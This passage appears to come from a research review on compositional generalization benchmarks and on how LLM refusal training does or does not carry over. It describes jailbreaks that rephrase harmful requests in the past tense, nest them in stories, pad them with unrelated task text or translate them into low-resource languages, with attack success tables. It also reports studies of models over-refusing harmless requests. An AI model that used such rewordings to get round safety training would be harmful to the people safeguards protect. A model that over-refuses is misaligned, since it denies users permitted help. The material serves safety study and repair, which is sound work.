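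A simpler notation can also make a test too easy. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) used a version of COGS without variables to test a prompting method that breaks sentences into grammatical parts. Wu and colleagues point out that this version turns "A zebra needs to walk" into a formula meaning that a zebra needs a zebra to walk, possibly a different one. A model can therefore score well without keeping track of whether the two mentions refer to the same zebra.

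### Whether the training set supports the intended rule

The modified subjects are open to the same objection as "jump" in SCAN, because a learner could reasonably conclude that modifiers belong only on objects. Wu and colleagues note that many languages treat subjects and objects differently, so even an ideal learner might not learn the rule the designers intended. Children get more evidence than a model trained on COGS. In a sample of speech to children, Kim and Linzen found 13 statements with a prepositional phrase attached to the subject and more than 100 with one attached to the object. They also found fragments such as "a disk from a game".

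Without training a model, Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, worked out which distinctions a learner would have to ignore for the training data to support each test sentence. If the learner ignores none, the data support only 26% of the test sentences. If it ignores where in a sentence a role occurs, and whether a noun is an agent, a theme or a recipient, the figure rises to 69% and now includes nearly all sentences like the hedgehog one. If it also treats all words of the same class alike, the figure is 96%.

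Deeply nested prepositional phrases are the main exception, with only 22% supported even then. To reach 98.5%, the learner has to treat "in", "on" and "beside" as interchangeable and merge other roles too. This reduces the entire training set to two sentence patterns, and such a learner would accept a great deal that is wrong.

### SLOG and recent models

COGS has only three structural cases, so Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023) created *SLOG*, a benchmark with 17. It adds relative clauses, questions and center embedding, in which one clause interrupts another ("the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held"). The scoring ignores variable names and the order of the parts. Training includes nesting at up to two levels and at four, so the test can measure performance separately at a skipped depth (three) and at depths greater than any in training (five to twelve).

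Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, built the parser with the best score so far. Its grammar records whether each word combines with a partner on its left or its right. The table compares the parser with the AM parser and two pretrained models, in percentages.

| SLOG case | T5 | LLaMA | AM parser | Left-right parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, depth 3 | 93.1 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
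| Prepositional phrases, depth 5–12 | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Clauses, depth 3 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 81.9 |
| Clauses, depth 5–12 | 5.3 | 12.1 | 100.0 | 64.8 |
| Center embedding, depth 3 | 64.1 | 50.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Center embedding, depth 5–12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| All 17 cases | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 | 90.7 |

LLaMA was almost perfectly accurate on prepositional phrases and clauses nested to the depth missing from training, but its accuracy fell sharply beyond four levels. The drop agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding about length, because the deepest SLOG sentences are also much longer than any in training.

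The new parser's 90.7% is partly due to its pretrained network, which is stronger than the AM parser's. With the AM parser's network, it scores 75.9%. Wei also chose the parser's grammatical categories to cover every structure in the test, including relative clauses and questions, so a person supplied much of the bias.

Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, describes an earlier system that learned its rules for combining words and scored 67.3%. Its successes were all or nothing. One category of questions had an average of 41.4%, but when Wei divided it into ten grammatical patterns, the system got every sentence right in six of them and every sentence wrong in the other four. (Wei attributes these failures to a complete lack of questions in the training set. Li and colleagues list some there, so the explanation can't be right as it stands.)

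Earlier training can also supply some of the missing bias. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024), two versions of T5 that were first trained to rearrange sentences scored 8 and 14 points higher than plain T5 on deep center embedding.

T5 and LLaMA date from 2020 and 2023, so their scores don't show how well the strongest current models would do on SLOG. The nearest recent evidence comes from a visual test. *COGITAO* (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, could apply sequences of transformations, such as rotations, to objects on a grid. Both did reasonably well on familiar combinations, but their scores fell sharply on new ones. Most models did significantly better when the instructions named the transformations ("rotate90") instead of using arbitrary codes ("t1"), so here too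 the wording of the task affected how much of the models' ability the test revealed.

### Requests inside requests

The argument from infinite language is strongest for nesting. The "lottery" spam filter performs the same operation on every message, however long, but a model that has to unpack a request inside a story inside another story needs more steps for each layer, and its training examples can only go down to a finite number of layers. The SLOG results suggest that a developer whose refusal examples go down to four layers could be fairly confident about how the model handles requests nested three layers deep, but not six.

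A model could handle wrappers such as "put this into a story", nested to any depth, if it extended the symmetry from the SCAN comparison, $h(g \cdot x) = h(x)$, to them and removed one layer at a time. But only some wrappers leave a request equally harmful. A story in which a baker explains step by step how to steal cookies from the jar is as useful to a thief as a direct answer, while a French translation of "How do I steal cookies from the jar?" is no use. A model that ignored every wrapper would refuse harmless requests, much as a learner that ignored the difference between "in" and "beside" would accept bad sentences.

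As with SCAN, refusal requires a simpler output than the test does. T5's success at copying out phrases suggests that a simpler output helps with nesting, as long as the model's shortcuts still work on the requests. A model that can't follow a request nested eight layers deep will also struggle to give a useful answer, so the danger is at depths where it can still answer but no longer refuses. Wu and colleagues' joined-up sentences suggest one easy precaution, which is to include harmful requests in long training inputs even when the nesting is shallow.

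### Scoring the wording or the meaning

Exact matching on COGS marks an answer wrong if it has the right meaning but the wrong variable number. A refusal test makes a similar mistake if it searches replies for phrases like "I can't help with that". It will count a model as complying when it declines in different words, or when it gives only safe general information, as OpenAI's safe-completions are meant to do. It will also count a model as refusing when it apologizes and then answers. If a harmful request asks for a poem and the model refuses in verse, the score may get worse even though the model still refuses.

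Research on parsing has moved toward scoring outputs by their meaning. In *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025) object that the usual measures capture surface overlap and not logical equivalence, and they add a theorem prover to check for equivalence. For refusal, the corresponding question is whether a reply would help someone do harm. No theorem prover can answer that, so a human or another model has to judge, and either can be wrong.

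Unlike a wrong variable number, a harmful answer does damage whether or not the model recognized the harm. BART represented sentence structure that it did not use, and a safety-trained model might likewise represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. The remedy would then be to train the model to act on what it already represents, and more examples of what counts as harmful might do little. A probe could help a developer find out whether a model fails to represent the harm or fails to act on it, but the probe would need examples of the unfamiliar requests. When Yao and Koller trained their probe only on the original COGS sentences, it scored between 0% and 27% on the structural cases, even though BART's representations contained the information.

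## Refusal tied to tense, sentence pattern and trigger words

The leading models of 2024 behaved much as if they had learned the tense rule from the cookie example, which covers harmful requests only in the present tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past, as "Explain how to bake bread" might become "How did people bake bread?" Models that had refused nearly all the original requests answered many of the rewritten ones.

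### The past-tense experiment

The requests came from a public test set that covers ten kinds of harm. The researchers tried up to 20 past-tense rewordings of each request and counted a success if any got a harmful answer. They then did the same with rewordings as questions about the future. The table gives attack success rates in percent. GPT-4 judged the answers for the first three columns of figures. The last column gives the past-tense results from a stricter judge, Llama-3 70B, which was instructed to count an answer only if it gave specific harmful details.

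| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 | 47 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 | 51 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 | 65 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 | 56 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 | 50 |
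| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 | 50 |

R2D2, a research model also trained against attacks made of meaningless text, had the highest attack success rates as judged by GPT-4. Llama-3 8B had the lowest past-tense rate, but it was the only model run with an added instruction to avoid harmful answers.

Some of the rise from 1% to 88% came from giving GPT-4o 20 chances to fail on each reworded request, but one rewording per request was enough to reach 57%. If every try had a 57% chance of getting a harmful answer, all 100 requests would almost certainly have gotten one within 20 tries. But GPT-4o never gave one for 12 of the requests, so its refusals were much more robust for some requests than for others.

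For most models, past-tense questions worked nearly every time on hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think this is probably because requests about harassment or sexual content contain more telltale words, which are often enough to produce a refusal in any tense. If so, these models had learned a mixture of the tense rule and the word rule.

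Better defenses against strings of meaningless text, a known attack, did not help GPT-4o resist past-tense questions. The strings worked on 47% of the harmful requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% with GPT-4o, but past-tense questions worked better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations for the lower success of future-tense questions. Refusal training may have included more requests about future or hypothetical events, or the models may treat questions about the past as harmless history. (The paper's appendix prints the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be, so readers cannot check exactly how the researchers produced the future-tense questions.)

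*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal still depended on grammatical form in all 16 open-weight models tested. More generally, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts* (Addepalli, 2025) concluded that safety training partly carries over to natural rewordings.

### A repair with 394 examples

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested whether direct evidence would close the gap. They took 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, paired each with the reply "Sorry, I can't help with that", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs mixed with ordinary conversations. They varied the share of refusals by changing the number of ordinary conversations. They kept the other 50 requests for testing and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

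| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fine-tuning data did not include the 50 test requests in any tense, but the 5% version gave no harmful answers to them. This suggests that the original safety training lacked evidence about tense rather than about each harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo already refused these requests when they were direct, and only needed examples showing that refusal also applies to questions about the past. Similarly, SCAN networks that had seen "around right" with one verb could handle it with most others. A developer therefore does not need a past-tense refusal for every harm, but somebody does have to notice that tense matters.

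The model may also have learned a broader rule than the researchers intended. All 394 past-tense examples they added were refusals, so they fit the rule "refuse questions about what people did in the past" as well as they fit the harm rule. Only history questions in the ordinary conversations could provide evidence against the broader rule. The harmless requests in the over-refusal test were apparently in their original wording, so the test would not detect a model that refused harmless past-tense questions, such as how people used to bake bread. The test requests also came from the same ten categories as the training requests, so the results show transfer to similar harms but not to very different ones.

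Every version had the same number of refusals. When they made up 5% of about 7,900 examples, no attacks succeeded, but when they made up 2% of about 19,700, a quarter of attacks did. The extra conversations presumably gave the model more practice at answering, which offset some of its practice at refusing. The bounds from learning theory are based on the number of examples, so they don't account for this effect.

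The 5% and 30% versions did equally well on attack success, but the 30% version refused almost three times as many harmless requests. Adding the attack success rate to the share of harmless requests refused gives a fairer comparison. A model that refused requests at random, regardless of harm, would have a total of at least 100%. The total was 77% for the original model, 22% for the 5% version and 61% for the 30% version. So, as far as this test can show, the 5% version got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Raising the share to 30% brought no further benefit and made the model refuse far too much.

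### Questions and commands

The rewording in the 2024 experiment both turned commands into questions and moved them into the past tense. To separate the effects of these changes, Klerings and colleagues wrote the same 100 harmful requests in eight grammatical forms. They then trained a Llama model that had only been pretrained, using three versions of a public instruction data set: one with no safety examples, one with safety examples phrased as commands, and one with safety examples in a mixture of forms. The table shows how often at least one of ten tries got a harmful answer.

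| Form of the request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |

After training on refusals of commands, the model answered none of the harmful commands but 38% of the present-tense questions. Putting the questions in the past tense raised that rate by another 20 percentage points. In this model, switching from commands to questions had a larger effect than changing the tense.

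The column without safety examples suggests that most of the difference between tenses did not come from safety training, because the model already answered past-tense questions 17 points more often than present-tense ones. Training on refusals of commands then lowered the answer rate by 31 points for present-tense questions and 28 for past-tense ones. So refusal generalized to questions in both tenses by about the same amount, but not enough to overcome the model's greater tendency to answer them.

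The model trained only on refusals of commands did worst on requests phrased as hypotheticals, a form not shown here, with a rate of 85%. Mixing the forms reduced this to 8% but raised the rate for commands from 0% to 23%, probably because the mixture contained fewer refusals of commands while most of the other data was still commands that the model should follow. Safety examples made up only 1% of the data, so covering more forms left fewer examples of each. Klerings and colleagues found no loss of general ability, but they do not report over-refusal for these models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from refusing more of everything.

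Klerings and colleagues attribute the problem to an imbalance in training data. In three public collections used after pretraining, between 59% and 87% of prompts, depending on the training stage, ended in a command rather than a question. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two of the collections had a more even balance of commands and questions in their safety examples, yet models trained on those collections still had the gap. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the imbalance in the rest of the data was too strong for the safety examples to offset.

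Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspected that models represent the past and present tenses differently, which might explain why refusal carries over between languages more easily than between tenses. To test whether models still distinguish harmful requests when the form changes, Klerings and colleagues trained a probe to separate harmful commands from harmless ones and then applied it to the other forms. It was about 70% accurate on all of them. That is modest compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but accuracy didn't fall when the form changed, whereas refusal did. As with BART on COGS, the information seems to be present in the model but not to determine its output.

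An experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, tested the cause more directly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features people can often interpret, and found a feature associated with commands. When they amplified it, the model refused every harmful request it had previously answered. Amplifying randomly chosen features by the same amount made it refuse only 18% of those requests. When they weakened the command feature, the model gave harmful answers to only 8% of the harmful commands, so its refusals also depended on something else, presumably the harm.

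Gemma seems to have learned something like "refuse requests that look harmful and are phrased as commands". Phrasing requests as commands increased both correct and incorrect refusals. Gemma refused all 100 harmful commands and 25 of 100 harmless ones that resembled them. With past-tense questions, it refused 83 of the harmful ones and 17 of the harmless ones.

### When a past-tense question deserves an answer

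Some of the answers in the past-tense experiment may not be errors. A question about how people did something in the past can be an ordinary historical one, and a general answer may be no more dangerous than an encyclopedia article. The two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, seemed to treat the requests this way. In the published summaries of their reasoning, they flagged requests as potentially harmful, but they often answered anyway because the requests referred to the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concede that many of the resulting answers were too generic to help an attacker much.

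The stricter judge's counts give a rough idea of how many answers this objection covers. It counted 65 successful attacks on GPT-4o where GPT-4 counted 88, and 50 on o1-preview where GPT-4 counted 78. If the stricter judge was right, about a quarter of GPT-4o's apparent failures and over a third of o1-preview's were acceptable answers. GPT-4o would still have given specific harmful details in response to 65 of the 100 requests, compared with one when the requests were direct.

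The future-tense results are also difficult to explain this way, because a question about the future is not a historical one. GPT-4o answered 61% of the future-tense questions, or 47% according to the stricter judge. In the training experiment by Klerings and colleagues, rewording the commands as present-tense questions was enough to produce most of the gap between commands and past-tense questions. The objection best fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 53% of the past-tense questions but only 5% of the future-tense ones.

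If some past-tense questions should be answered, the repair is also harder to evaluate. A model that learned to refuse all such questions would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would also refuse history students. A better test would use pairs of past-tense questions on the same topic, where only one answer would help someone do harm today. OpenAI's safe-completions training avoids part of the problem because the model can describe what happened and leave out the instructions.

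### Sentence patterns and subject areas

A model might also associate a grammatical pattern with a subject area. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) defines a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun. If nearly all the geography questions in training share one pattern, a model could learn to respond to that pattern with a country's name, whatever the words mean.

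They built a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts to test whether models do this. Each example linked two names, such as Paris and France, and each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. They used neutral wording, such as "Paris has a well-known association with France", so that it would not reveal the subject. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, and tested them on patterns that matched the subject and on patterns taken from other subjects. The scores below are for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters.

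| Test sentence | Matching pattern | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms in the same pattern | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms in the same pattern | 93% | 56% |
| Random words in the same pattern | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase in a different pattern | 84% | 50% |

The model scored as well with antonyms, which contradict the original meaning, as with synonyms, but much worse when the sentence pattern came from another subject. With the training wording, this drop was 51 points for the smallest model and 54 for the largest, so a larger model was no better protected. But the pattern was not enough by itself, since filling it with random words made the score collapse. The paper's most striking example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical of the models trained for the study.

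When the neutral wording reveals only that Paris is associated with something, the sentence pattern is the best available clue to which fact counts as correct in training, so a sensible learner would use it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to rely on sentence patterns, but not that it would prefer them to meaning when both are informative.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same habit in existing models, using public data sets that present each task in a few fixed templates. On a task that asks whether a tweet is positive or negative, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy fell from 85% to 48% when the prompt used a synonymous version of a template that counted as unfamiliar for that example. GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 36%. But the researchers could not see which template went with which example in training, so they counted a template as familiar if the model had got the example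 right with it. Sorting templates this way will tend to produce a drop even if the model fails for another reason, such as confusing wording. They also acknowledge that they don't know whether GPT-4o was trained on these data sets.

Their safety case study tested whether a model would refuse less often if a harmful request included a sentence pattern from an unrelated kind of task whose training data contained no refusals. They added such text to 1,000 harmful requests, and in the most extreme condition OLMo-2's refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5%. This shows that irrelevant text can greatly reduce refusals, but it is weak evidence that the pattern was responsible. When the researchers kept the pattern and replaced the words with synonyms, the refusal rate was 36%, about the same as with a paraphrase that had a different pattern. Much of the drop must therefore have come from the particular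 words. The added text also asked for something else, which may have distracted the model from the harmful request. The answers it gave instead of refusing were not necessarily all harmful, though the paper gives two examples that were.

### Harmless content that triggers refusal

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* measures how far the opposite error, over-refusal, spreads from the harmless parts of harmful training requests. The researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each harmful request in a safety-training set, and they call the harmless remainder a refusal trigger. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents from the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three increasing distances from the original. The most distant rewrites were as vague as a question about safely obtaining documents from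 an office.

They tested these texts on a version of Llama 3 that other developers had modified to rarely refuse, both before and after safety training on a mix of refusals and ordinary answers.

| Harmless text | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Same content in new words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One detail changed or dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% |

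New wording made almost no difference, but removing content did. The model had therefore learned something broader than the word rule, closer to "refuse requests about the things that harmful requests were about". It did generalize, since it recognized the same content in different words, but it followed the wrong feature of the examples. When trained on refusals alone, the model refused at least 96% of the harmless texts at every distance.

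As a remedy, they propose adding the triggers to the training set with helpful answers. They compared 248 examples of this kind with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. With Alpaca, the model refused 57% of ordinary user requests in one test set and 96% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 21% and 1% with the 248 matched examples. Attack success on one set of harmful requests fell from 86% before safety training to 8.0% with the matched examples and 1.4% with Alpaca.

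The matched examples work like the question about stealing second base, which shows that the word "steal" alone is no reason to refuse. Alpaca's examples seldom pair the content of a harmful request with a helpful answer, so thousands of them can leave the wrong rule in place. How close the harmless examples were to the harmful requests mattered here too. When the researchers used vaguer rewrites as the harmless examples, the refusal rate on ordinary requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, and attack success fell from 8.0% to about 4%.

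The mathematics result probably exaggerates the advantage, because arithmetic has little in common with the triggers. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of supervised training, the model trained with Alpaca refused no mathematics problems. Even after supervised training with the matched examples, the model refused 56% of the harmless requests in a set designed to resemble harmful ones, up from 10% before safety training.

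The wording of the refusals also has an effect. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim trained Llama-3.1 8B on several versions of 256 safety examples. When the responses began with a stock refusal and then explained the problem, the model fully answered only 39% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. When they removed the stock sentence and kept the explanation, it fully answered 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. They suggest that a model trained on a formulaic refusal tends to connect it with superficial features of the prompt. The repair by Andriushchenko and Flammarion used only a stock sentence, which may have contributed to its high over-refusal.

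### Measuring both errors

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compares 21 open-weight models and finds almost no correlation between how often a model over-refuses and how often it complies with harmful requests (−0.03, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off). Four of the models illustrate the range of results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
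| Llama-3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Llama and Qwen look equally safe to an evaluator who measures only harmful compliance, but Llama refuses about 14 times as many harmless requests as Qwen. An evaluator who measures only over-refusal would rank DeepSeek above Qwen. Airavata, a model from India, does badly on both measures, so a model that refuses often is not necessarily safe.

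The audit concludes that the two errors are effectively independent, but that conclusion depends heavily on Airavata. Without it, the audit's figures give a correlation of roughly −0.4, a moderate trade-off. Even a correlation of zero would only mean that one error doesn't help predict the other across models from different developers. A developer adjusting a single model can still face a trade-off, as happened in the repair with past-tense refusals.

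Over-refusal is also easier to measure reliably than harmful compliance. The audit used two language models as judges, and their scores had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. The scores differed mostly on answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help, the kind that makes the past-tense results hard to interpret.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that evaluators can make large errors when they search for stock phrases instead of using a judge. The phrase search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 33%, compared with 21% according to judges, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. It put Claude Opus 5's rate at 7%, compared with 11.5% according to judges, because the model phrased its refusals conversationally.

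The same paper finds that the older over-refusal tests have become too easy. Six recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, but between 15% and 45% in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. A claim of low over-refusal, such as the one Anthropic makes for Opus 5, therefore depends heavily on the test. A classifier separate from the model can also block prompts, and more safety training for the model would not correct the classifier's mistakes. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, such a classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

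Ordinary users see far fewer refusals. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three open-weight models on 100,000 real user prompts, some of which may have been harmful. But a low average can hide a high rate for a particular group. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology research prompts, the models together refused 20% of the prompts written as legitimate research requests, and three of the models refused more than half.

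Refusals in *RefusalBench* increased with risk when all the models were combined, as they should if the models were responding to harm. But GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the harmless prompts and 52% of the borderline ones. A model that was merely too cautious would refuse too many harmless prompts, but it would still refuse borderline ones more often, so GPT-5.5 must have been responding partly to something other than risk. The reversal came from four subfields that involve biological design.

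## Refusal across languages

A set of refusals written entirely in English fits both the rule "refuse harmful requests" and the rule "refuse harmful requests in English". A model trained on such a set usually behaves as if it had learned a rule somewhere between the two. If asked in French how to steal browser cookies, it will probably refuse, but it may well answer the same question in Yoruba.

Early findings were mixed. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues got harmful answers by translating standard test requests out of English. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) recount in *Minionese* that in 2024 Yue Deng and colleagues found unsafe output about three times as often in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, as in high-resource ones. Other groups found that safety training in English also made models safer in other languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026)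 object in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* that this encouraging evidence comes mostly from literal translations into high-resource languages.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, grouped by their share of a large public collection of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten most common languages, 78.9% in the next seven and 43.9% in the six rarest.

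### How far English-only training reaches

Those models had received safety data that outsiders cannot inspect, so the gap could just reflect which languages that data covered. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, controlled the data. They took two Llama models in which other developers had suppressed refusal, and trained them on different mixtures of 12 European languages to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer. The lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

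| Training languages | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language. In the 70B model, the highest remaining rates of harmful answers were in Slovenian (19.8%) and Slovak (13.5%). More data helped, but the choice of languages seems to have mattered too. Using six times as many examples, all from high-resource languages, lowered the rate in lower-resource languages only from 9.1% to 5.2%. Doubling that larger dataset by adding the other six languages lowered the rate to 0.8%.

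The 8B model does not fit this pattern. The paper's text says the balanced mixture gave the lowest rates for both models, but in the paper's own figures the 8B model did better on average with English alone. One possible reason is that the 8B model often switched languages. After English-only training, the share of its replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the lowest attack success of the ready-made models tested, never above 2%, and it almost always refused with the same English sentence. This prevents harm, but a Slovak speaker may not understand the refusal.

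Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time and found that refusal transferred much better in some directions than in others. The model trained in English answered 6.2% of the harmful requests in Latvian, fewer than the 8.1% answered by the model trained in Latvian. But the Latvian-trained model answered 35% of the harmful requests in English. Transfer was stronger between related languages. The model trained in Slovak answered 4.6% of the harmful requests in Czech, compared with 17.6% in English.

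Both Llama models in these experiments had been through safety training before other developers suppressed its effects, so a few thousand English examples may have restored their earlier refusal behavior instead of extending a new one. The experiments therefore can't show how refusal would spread in a model that had never had it. Results also vary between models. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), training only on high-resource languages left Gemma-2 9B with a 1.2% attack success rate on a translated test set. The rate for Qwen3-8B was 5.9% on the same test set and 23.4% on another.

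### The refusal direction

To find out why refusal carries over, researchers look inside the model. As a model processes a request, each layer of the network represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. Write $a(x)$ for the activations at some chosen layer for the request $x$. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied the difference between two averages:

$$r = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{harmful}} a(x) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{harmless}} a(x).$$

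Each request can be scored by how far its activations lie along the refusal direction, and harmful requests tend to score higher. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken the direction inside a running model. If the model's refusals then change, the direction helps cause them. Researchers could not establish this with a probe that only reads the activations.

The name "refusal direction" can mislead. A model with good safety training refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, so the subtraction cannot separate recognizing harm from deciding to refuse. Aziz and colleagues calculate the same difference and call it a harmfulness direction.

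Arditi's group worked in English. For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 other languages and tested several families of open models. A direction calculated from English requests also controlled refusal in the other languages, as did directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai requests. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma-2 9B reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

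If one direction controls refusal in all these languages, the large differences in refusal rates need explaining. Wang and colleagues suggest that the directions are roughly parallel, but that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated along them in some languages. They measured this with silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are higher when the two kinds of request form tight, well-separated groups. In Llama-3.1 8B, English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32, Chinese 0.23 and German 0.22. This kind of separation cannot be the whole explanation, because the model complied with 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, even though Yoruba had the higher score.

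### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three more and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
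| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Here poor separation and poor refusal do occur together. Directions from English and Belarusian affected refusal in all four languages tested, though the Belarusian one had only a small effect in Bashkir. Directions from Bashkir and Tajik had no useful effect even in their own languages.

Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, and that directions from the two worst languages do not reliably affect refusal in any language. The figures support the first claim better than the second. Weakening the Tajik direction reduced refusals in Belarusian from about 75% to 28%, and in English from 95% to 67%. Weakening the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English but some in Belarusian. Tests on Bashkir and Tajik are less informative because the model already refused so few requests in those languages that refusals could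 not fall much further.

A likely reason for the asymmetry is that a direction depends on the contrast used to compute it. If the model barely distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Bashkir, subtracting the averages leaves mostly noise. Strengthening the English direction still reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore be pushed into refusing in these languages, but this doesn't show that it recognizes harm in them, since a strong enough push could make it refuse harmless requests as well.

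These results come from one model and machine-translated requests. Ivanova checked the translations through Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir. The compliance figure counts every reply that isn't a refusal, including replies to any requests that a garbled translation made harmless or incomprehensible. In Belarusian, 24.7% of replies were not refusals, but only about 16% counted as successful attacks.

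### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may still have detected the harm. To test this, Aziz and colleagues calculated a direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. Even the lowest rates were far above the 50% expected from chance.

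The information needed to identify harmful requests was present in low-resource languages, but the scores were lower overall, so fewer harmful requests reached the level at which the model refuses. That level seems to have been calibrated for languages in which the same requests score higher.

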